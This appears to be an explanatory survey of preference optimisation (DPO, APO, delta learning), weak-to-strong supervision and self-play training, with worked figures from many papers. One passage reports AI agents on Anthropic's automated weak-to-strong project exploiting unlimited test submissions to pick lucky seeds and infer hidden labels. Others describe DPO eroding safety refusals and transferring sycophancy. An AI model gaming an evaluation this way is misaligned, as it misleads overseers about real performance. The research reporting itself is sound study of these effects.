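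## Preference pairs in which both answers are weaker than the model

A preference label can be correct even when the model should not copy the chosen answer. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of two answers that score 8 and 6 out of 10, used to train a model whose own answers usually score 9. The label is correct because the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one, but the model may get worse if training makes the chosen answer more likely.

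Both answers in a preference pair are often weaker than the model being trained. In UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset with answers from many models, about 80% of the chosen answers came from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a leaderboard based on human votes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the model D'Oosterlinck and colleagues were training.

### What DPO leaves open

Like SPIN's loss, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, given a fixed reference model. Suppose a model can give four answers to a prompt, which score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the training pair ranks the 8 above the 6. The table shows the probability of each answer before training and under three possible outcomes of training.

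| | Scores 9 | Scores 8 (chosen) | Scores 6 (rejected) | Scores 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 8.44 |
| Chosen answer rises | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 8.02 |
| Both fall, best answer gains | 0.885 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 8.83 |
| Both fall, worst answer gains | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.205 | 7.66 |

In all three outcomes, the chosen answer goes from twice as probable as the rejected one to 20 times as probable. With β = 0.1, the loss on the pair therefore falls from 0.69 to 0.58 each time, although only one outcome improves the model.

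*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a rule for a single training step, under which an answer gains probability if it wins more often than the model's current probabilities imply. At the start of DPO the implied win rate is one half for every pair, so an answer that always wins should gain probability, but in practice it often loses probability.

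### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It occurs when preference training lowers the loss but the chosen answers become less probable on average. The displacement is benign if the answers that become more probable are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The probability of the preferred answer can fall during training with a single prompt and one-word answers. Razin and colleagues gave models a statement and trained them to prefer one reply to another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of it went to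 harmless variants such as "yes".

Their explanation comes from how a model scores possible next tokens. It takes the dot product of each token's vector and a vector for the current context. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out. Suppose "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, and the first number in each token's vector stands for negation and the second for mildness, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1, −1) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (0, 1). A step in that direction lowers the score of "Never", raises that of "Yes", and leaves that of "No" unchanged. If "Yes" was initially more probable than "Never", the probability of "No" falls. This example ignores changes to the token vectors, which also occur in training.

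For longer answers, the researchers measure similarity with the score

CHES(y_w, y_l) = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's context vectors over the chosen and rejected answers. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen answers lost, and in the groups with low scores they gained. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

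Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, using pairs of its own answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the two were similar. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term for the chosen answer, as CPO does, also prevented it but increased refusals less than filtering the pairs did.

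*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both answers also fall sharply on test pairs not used in training, so the effect is not limited to memorised examples.

### Setting the direction in advance

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' remedy is to specify whether the chosen answer should gain or lose. Write r(y) for the term β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) in the DPO loss. Their method, anchored preference optimization (APO), has two main versions:

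L_zero = −σ( r(y_w) ) + σ( r(y_l) )

L_down = σ( r(y_w) ) − σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) )

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits a model that is worse than the chosen answers. APO-down lowers both, the rejected one by more, which suits a model that is better than the chosen answers. The two terms of its loss push the chosen answer's probability in opposite directions and cancel exactly at the start of training, so that probability begins to fall only after the rejected answer's fall has opened a gap between the two.

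For the model that usually scores 9, APO-zero would lead to the first outcome in the table, and APO-down would lead to one of the other two. APO-down does not control which of the two occurs, because neither term in its loss refers to the answers that gain probability.

The researchers tested both versions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. One dataset used UltraFeedback's own pairs, in which the chosen answers were mostly weaker than the model's. In another, the rejected answer was the model's own, and the chosen answer was the same text lightly revised by GPT-4-turbo. The table gives the average change in accuracy over 18 checkpoints on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. The model's accuracy was about 41% before training.

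| Chosen answers | Test version | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from weaker models | June 2024 | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| Mostly from weaker models | August 2024 | +2.85 | +1.26 | +3.52 |
| Revised by GPT-4-turbo | June 2024 | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| Revised by GPT-4-turbo | August 2024 | +2.77 | +4.39 | −3.61 |

The predicted version won in all four rows, and choosing the wrong one hurt performance. The prediction held less clearly on a third dataset, in which the model wrote both answers and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one. The preferred answers were slightly above the model's usual level, so APO-zero should have been the better choice. It produced the best single checkpoint, but APO-down had the higher average.

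DPO can lower accuracy even when the chosen answers are strong. When GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch, DPO lowered accuracy on the June test by an average of 6.94 points, while SFT on the same answers raised it by 0.49. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that this happens because independently written answers differ in many irrelevant ways, and contrastive training exploits all of them.

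### Improving a model with answers worse than its own

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, hypothesize that the difference in quality between two weak answers can improve a model even when imitating the better answer would harm it. They tested this by removing every UltraFeedback answer written by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training two Llama models on the rest, and averaging each model's scores over eight benchmarks.

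| Model | Before | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The 8B model gained only 0.6 points from DPO, but it lost 7.8 points from imitating the chosen answers in the same pairs. In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues trained the same model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, so on average the chosen answers were exactly as good as the model. Its score rose to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and reversing the preference labels lowered it to 63.2.

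A simpler test used the number of bold section headings as the measure of quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

In the successful pairs, both answers had fewer headings than the model already wrote, but the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading.

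Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to ordinary post-training, using the open model Tülu 3. Its developers had collected answers from many models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o to grade them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues started from the same SFT model, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, but used no judge. They took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller model in the same family.

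| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched the original at a fraction of the cost. However, the Qwen 3B model is weaker than Tülu only on average. It scores 63.1 on MATH, where Tülu started at 31.2 and finished at 42.6, so part of Tülu's gain could be ordinary learning from a stronger model. The evidence from the 1.5B model is cleaner. It scores 66.2 on GSM8K, well below Tülu's initial 76.0, yet Tülu improved to 79.8.

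### Why the difference can lead past both answers, and too far

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If π_w and π_l are the distributions of the chosen and rejected answers, and the two answers in each pair are independent, then

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

DPO starts from π_ref and favours whatever is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. The chosen answers do not have to be typical of the model or better than its own. SPIN's update is the special case in which the model itself generates the rejected answers.

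Suppose the numbers of headings follow Poisson distributions, a standard model for counts, with averages of 3 in the chosen answers, 2 in the rejected ones and 5.9 in the model's. The formula then gives a new average of

5.9 × (3/2)^(1/β)

which is about 8.9 for β = 1 and 340 for β = 0.1. Training normally stops well before the exact minimum, but the calculation shows why the model could pass both training answers and keep going. The preference for 3 over 2 contains no information about how many headings would be too many. In this test 81 headings counted as a success, because the researchers had defined quality as the number of headings. If the real goal were a readable answer, the same training would have overshot badly.

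Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each classifier is a vector θ that labels an input x as 1 if θ·x is at least 0, and the vector θ* labels every input correctly. A classifier's accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*. Let α_0, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. Training pushes the student towards the stronger teacher's labels and away from the weaker one's, which on average moves it in the direction

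v = θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

This direction leans towards θ* whenever α_c is greater than α_r, however bad both teachers are. With a suitable number of training steps, the student very probably improves if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 ⟨e_0, e_v⟩

where e_0 and e_v are the parts of the student's direction and of v that are perpendicular to θ*. These parts represent errors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular to each other, so the right-hand side is close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of such pairs of teachers to help.

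The improvement may be tiny, though. If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. The gain disappears after roughly twice as much training, and with unlimited training accuracy falls towards 57%, below that of either teacher. Accuracy falls because v contains the teachers' errors as well as the useful signal, and those errors accumulate.

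Errors that both teachers make cancel out of v, which is an advantage over imitation, but training still pushes the student towards errors that only the stronger teacher makes, because those don't cancel.

### Gap or quality

Geng and colleagues tested how much the chosen answer's quality matters by building 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's performance rose with the average gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than Tülu, helped less than their gap predicted. But once the model writing the chosen answers was about as good as Tülu, using a stronger one brought little benefit. DPO with answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model.

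The two failures came from training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model, which left it worse than before. Both answers in a pair became less likely during training. Since both were much better than what Tülu would have written, Geng and colleagues suspect that training suppressed good behaviour. This is likelihood displacement in a setting where Tülu should probably have imitated both answers.

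Pan and colleagues reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. They trained the same Tülu SFT model on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. AlpacaEval 2, in the table, uses a language model to judge open-ended answers.

| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 | 46.8 |
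| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 58.0 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 61.3 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 62.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 58.7 |

Replacing a low-quality chosen answer with the best one added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while replacing a high-quality rejected answer with the worst one added 2.9. Pan and colleagues also improved the chosen answers while keeping the quality gap within each pair roughly constant, which added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4.

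Much of this is compatible with delta learning. Even the pairs of low and worst answers doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score, and both studies found that widening the gap helps little beyond a certain size. The studies measured quality on different scales, so it is unclear whether Pan and colleagues' smaller gaps were already past Geng and colleagues' threshold of 0.55.

Studies disagree on whether improving the chosen answer keeps helping once it is above the model's own level. The choice of test probably explains part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2, while GSM8K scores varied by less than two points. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, mathematics, code or instruction-following, so a large effect on conversation would have looked smaller in the average.

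Pan and colleagues also argue that a model is unlikely to become much better than its chosen answers. But their example uses rejected answers from the starting model and β = 1, which reduces the formula above to π_w. If the rejected answers come from a weaker model, the target is no longer π_w. They also prove that DPO doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the data. That can hold only if training on one answer doesn't affect others, and the model with 81 headings is a clear counterexample.

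An older proposal, *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), discards pairs whose chosen answers are poor. A developer combining it with delta learning should set the quality threshold near the model's own level, since Geng and colleagues found little benefit from a higher one on average. For a chat assistant, though, Pan and colleagues' results are a good reason to set it higher.

### Reasoning models and search agents

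Later developers have used the method at scale, often with strong chosen answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes 200,000 prompts for its reasoning models, with chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) says that a first attempt at DPO with this kind of data left the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. Instella-MoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and a mechanism for spreading the work evenly was changing the main subnetwork for 54% of tokens. With that mechanism off, the figure fell to 5% and DPO improved the model's answers without harming its reasoning, so the data were evidently not the cause of the earlier failure.

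Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested weak pairs on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. In each pair, they labeled a 7B model's mathematical reasoning as preferred over a 3B model's, without checking the answers. DPO on these pairs improved the 8B model about as much as DPO on verified solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, while SFT on the 7B model's reasoning made the 8B model worse.

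Another experiment by Lee and colleagues makes the reason for the gains less certain. They took solutions from a single 4B model and trained the student on preference pairs with every combination of right and wrong final answers. All four combinations raised its mathematics score from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the one in which the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But it is unclear why a wrong solution would contain better reasoning than a right one when the same model wrote both. Some of the improvement may come from DPO itself, regardless of the labels. That cannot explain all of Geng and colleagues' results, because performance fell when they reversed the labels.

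Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3-8B separately on pairs from three model families. Its average on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2, and merging the three sets of weight changes raised it to 79.3. Training on all the pairs together raised it to only 74.9. The size-based labels were rough, since among the reasoning pairs with exactly one correct answer, the larger model had written that answer only about two-thirds of the time.

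Preference pairs from ZeroSearch models, which were trained as search agents with a simulated search engine, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the multi-step questions in MuSiQue by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues saw a similar failure with another self-training method. They suspect that the larger and smaller ZeroSearch models had trained on tasks of different difficulty, so the models differed in kind as well as in quality. DPO also reduced the share of correctly formatted search steps from 0.97 to 0.83. The researchers restored it by switching to ORPO, an objective with a built-in SFT term.

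### What else the difference contains

The least favourable evidence comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took the prompts from a dataset built with many models and a judge, and regenerated the answers with a single pair of models. The original data improved all of the first six students they tested. Pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B made three of them worse and helped the other three little or not at all. For a seventh student, OLMo2-1B-SFT, the original data added 4.8 points on average, while single model pairs from several families lowered its score by 0.14.

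They blame features that identify the author of an answer. If the chosen model shows some feature in a share p_c of its answers and the rejected model in a share p_r, a classifier that looks only at that feature picks the chosen answer with accuracy

1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

If one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, and one uses bullet points 80% of the time and the other 30%, bullet points alone predict 75% of the labels, however much data there is. In the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. For another pair of models, a classifier using only formatting perfectly separated the two models' answers to GSM8K problems. The students also learned to tell chosen answers from rejected ones much more accurately than with the original data, but did no better on benchmarks. Human-first pairs allow the same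 shortcut when the model can detect who wrote each answer.

Drawing answers from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved the average result for three of four students, but it remained well below the result with judged data. Author-specific features therefore seem to be only part of the problem. Curci and colleagues did not rerun the student and generator combinations that had worked for Geng and colleagues, so their results show that the recipe is unreliable but not that the original gains were spurious. Many of Curci and colleagues' chosen answers also came from models much stronger than the students, so weak chosen answers were not the main cause of the poor results.

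The difference between two models can include harmful traits as well as harmless formatting. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. OLMo-3-7B did so 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. About half of the DPO data consisted of pairs that ranked Qwen3-32B's answers above Qwen3-0.6B's, and the larger Qwen model is 22.5 times as likely to give in as the smaller one. Training only on those pairs raised OLMo's rate to 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%.

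Across 15 pairs of generators, Blank and colleagues found that the log ratio of the two models' rates of giving in to a mistaken user explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. The formula for π_DPO would suggest this, since it also depends on a ratio between the chosen and rejected models. The training data contained no examples of this behavior, and removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect. Both versions of APO passed on the trait at least as strongly as DPO did, while SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

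## Training past the level of the demonstrators

Delta learning can improve a model using two answers that are both worse than its own, because the preference label adds information about which of the two is better. Any other method that takes a model past its demonstrators also needs extra information. This can come from agreement among many people who make different mistakes, from knowledge the model gained in pre-training, from an automatic test of the result, or from people who can recognise a good answer they could not have written.

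### Averaging out mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word to describe a model that earns more reward than the best of its demonstrators. They prove that a perfect imitator cannot do this by ordinary sampling if every demonstrator is equally likely to answer each prompt. The imitator's policy is then the average of the demonstrators' policies, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than the best one.

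Lowering the temperature can change the result. Temperature, τ, is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities when it generates an answer:

π_τ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^(1/τ)

At a sampling temperature of τ = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. If a chess model gives a good move a probability of 0.6 and a bad one 0.4, it plays the good move 69% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 98% of the time at τ = 0.1. When τ is close to zero, it almost always plays the most probable move, the one that would win a vote among its demonstrators.

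Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 50 million parameters each on Lichess games, one using only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The games were plain text, with no statement of the rules or of which moves were good. The researchers measured each model's rating by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500.

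Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the weakest model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one terrible move. If different players make different mistakes, the sensible move is still the most common one in the data.

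The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that these players' moves were less varied. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, but that a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. This fits the evidence from Maia that players of similar strength share bad habits, which a vote cannot remove.

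### A vote among five players

Suppose a position offers two plausible moves, and each of five players finds the right one 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

so the group does better than any of its members. If all five always make the same mistakes, they vote unanimously and are right 60% of the time.

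Real players are somewhere in between. Suppose they are right 80% of the time in half of all positions, but only 40% of the time in the other half, where most of them choose a tempting but wrong move. Each player is still right 60% of the time overall.

| Mistakes | One player | Vote of 5 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| Identical | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| More common in the same positions | 60% | 63% | 51% |

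In the last row, the large group does worse than a single player because it almost always chooses the tempting wrong move. A model trained on millions of games and sampled at a low temperature behaves like the large group. It gets the full benefit of averaging where most players are right, but loses the occasional correct move where most are wrong.

### When only a few people know the answer

A model can give the right answer even when most of its demonstrators are wrong, if their wrong answers are scattered. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by fine-tuning GPT-2 on paragraphs from simulated experts writing about fictional people and places. Each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, so for a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. The model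 completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

Shared misconceptions need a different solution, which is for people to write mostly about what they know. If eight laypeople share a false belief about the law and two lawyers know better, the false belief outnumbers the correct one eight to two. But if each lawyer writes ten times as much about the law as each layperson, the correct belief outnumbers the false one 20 to eight. In another of Abreu and colleagues' experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, yet the model still approached perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they rarely wrote about subjects they didn't know. But the experiment seems to have given each expert separate random errors, so it doesn't show how strong a shared misconception this solution can overcome.

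A model can also combine facts from different people. One expert may know who founded a company and another where the founder was born, so neither can say where the company's founder was born. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. It answered more than 60% correctly when it wrote down the intermediate fact first. However, the training data already contained every piece of the answer. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that removing errors in chess is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert.

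### Using what the model already knows

Sometimes the model knows the answer and the demonstrations only have to show it what the task is. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by using small models in place of human supervisors. They fine-tuned a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

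PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where "student" is the score of the strong model trained on weak labels, and "ceiling" is its score with correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that merely matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost zero with the weakest supervisors to more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. It was usually only about 10% on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real alignment training.

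The student may learn to predict what its supervisor would say instead of what is true. With unlimited data and perfect training it would do so, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

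*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reduced the problem with an extra loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level supervisor, this raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks to nearly 0.8. The student also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But the term would presumably strengthen the student's own mistakes, and it helped little or did harm on some datasets.

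### Which errors the student inherits

A teacher's accuracy alone does not determine how much the student gains. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that is 60% accurate and reaches 75% by learning from a teacher that is only 70% accurate. This is possible if the two get different questions right. For instance, if both are right on 45% of questions, only the teacher on 25%, and only the student on 15%, then at least one of them is right on 85%. The student can therefore reach 75% without getting any question right that both initially got wrong.

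Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the mathematics for a simple case, in which training gives the student the closest approximation to the supervisor's labels that it can represent. The supervisor's error then has two perpendicular parts, e_in, which the student can represent, and e_out, which it can't. If A is the squared error the student would have with perfect labels, then

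supervisor's squared error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

student's squared error = A + ‖e_in‖²

The student inherits all of e_in but none of e_out, the part of the error it cannot represent, so its error is lower than its supervisor's when ‖e_out‖² is greater than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers fit a squared error with parts of 4 and 1, and A = 2, where the student's error is 3 if e_out is the larger part and 6 if it is the smaller.

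They also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data cannot always show which situation a developer is in. A limited number of correct labels can settle the question. The proofs cover students that respond linearly to their labels, such as a simple classifier on top of a frozen network, but not ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model.

The result is worrying for human supervision, because a language model trained on human text can probably represent human mistakes very well. Burns and colleagues raise the same concern about their own experiments. Their larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, possibly because a small model's errors look arbitrary to a large model and are hard to learn from limited data, whereas human misconceptions are more familiar. The students had also seen plenty of human-level work in pre-training, which may have made the right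 behaviour too easy to draw out. A model meant to exceed all human work would have no examples of work at its intended level.

### Weak supervision in 2026

Newer methods recover more of the gap by choosing which weak labels to use. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a weak teacher's answer was correct, based on the teacher's internal activity. They trained this filter on MMLU, where correct answers were available, then applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be correct. The table gives the students' average accuracy on those datasets. The teachers scored 43.1% (OLMo2-1B) and 52.6% (Qwen3-0.6B).

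| Teacher and student | Before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B and 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B and 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Across eight combinations of teacher and student, trusted labels were statistically as good as correct ones in five, better in one and worse in two. The filter was much less effective when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also needs access to the teacher's internal activity, so a developer could not use it on human demonstrators.

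Another 2026 project, Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (covered in Import AI, April 2026), gave the problem to AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand, with a weak model of 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one of 4 billion. The best method had a PGR of 0.23 on predicting preferences between chat answers. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

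The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and used this to pick lucky random seeds and work out some of the hidden test labels. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method combines the strong model's own preference between answers with an estimate of how reliable the weak label is, much as REALM does for human annotators. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but in production it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they had not found a good way to elicit the larger model's preferences, since the ones they obtained were too weak to correct the labels. If so, the method had too little latent knowledge to work with.

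### Go without human games

An automatic check can supply information that neither the demonstrators nor the model has. The best-known example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Quanta Magazine (2017) reports that early versions learned to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then improved by playing against themselves. In March 2016 one of these versions beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, four games to one, so it had evidently surpassed the amateurs it learned from.

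Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and knew only the rules. In each position, a neural network estimates a probability p(a) for every move a and a value v for the likely result. A search then explores 1,600 continuations and produces an improved set of move probabilities, s(a). When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the training loss is

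L = (z − v)² − Σ_a s(a) log p(a)

The second term has the same form as the SFT loss, but the program's own search replaces the human demonstrator. Unlike a human, the search gets stronger as the network improves.

Silver and colleagues compared four versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

| Version | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
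| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) say the program is strong because it is not limited by human knowledge.

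Some of the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero comes from network design rather than the human games. In a separate test, two design changes each added about 600 Elo points, which together would cover most of the gap. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. But it also had hand-designed inputs, so even the 327-point gap between them may not be entirely due to starting from human games.

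The clearest evidence comes from Silver and colleagues, who trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's solely to predict human moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training, so by then predicting human moves more accurately no longer meant playing better.

### Reasoning without human examples

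Answers to some questions in mathematics and programming can also be checked automatically. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the company DeepSeek, describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without human examples of reasoning. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, it started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had already learned from a vast amount of text. The developers skipped SFT because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

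For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded correct final answers, or code that passed its tests, and also checked that the reasoning was inside the required tags. Training then raised or lowered the probability of each answer according to its advantage:

A_i = ( r_i − mean of the 16 rewards ) / ( their standard deviation )

Ignoring the reward for format, suppose four of the 16 answers are right. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of finding at least one correct answer among 16, but at 0.1% the chance is less than 2%. Training can therefore take a model past its demonstrators only if the model already succeeds sometimes.

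DeepSeek's starting model succeeded often enough for training to improve it. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown examples of either.

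The reward covered only the answer and its format, so the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model also had limited ability to write and to answer open-ended questions, where no program could check the result.

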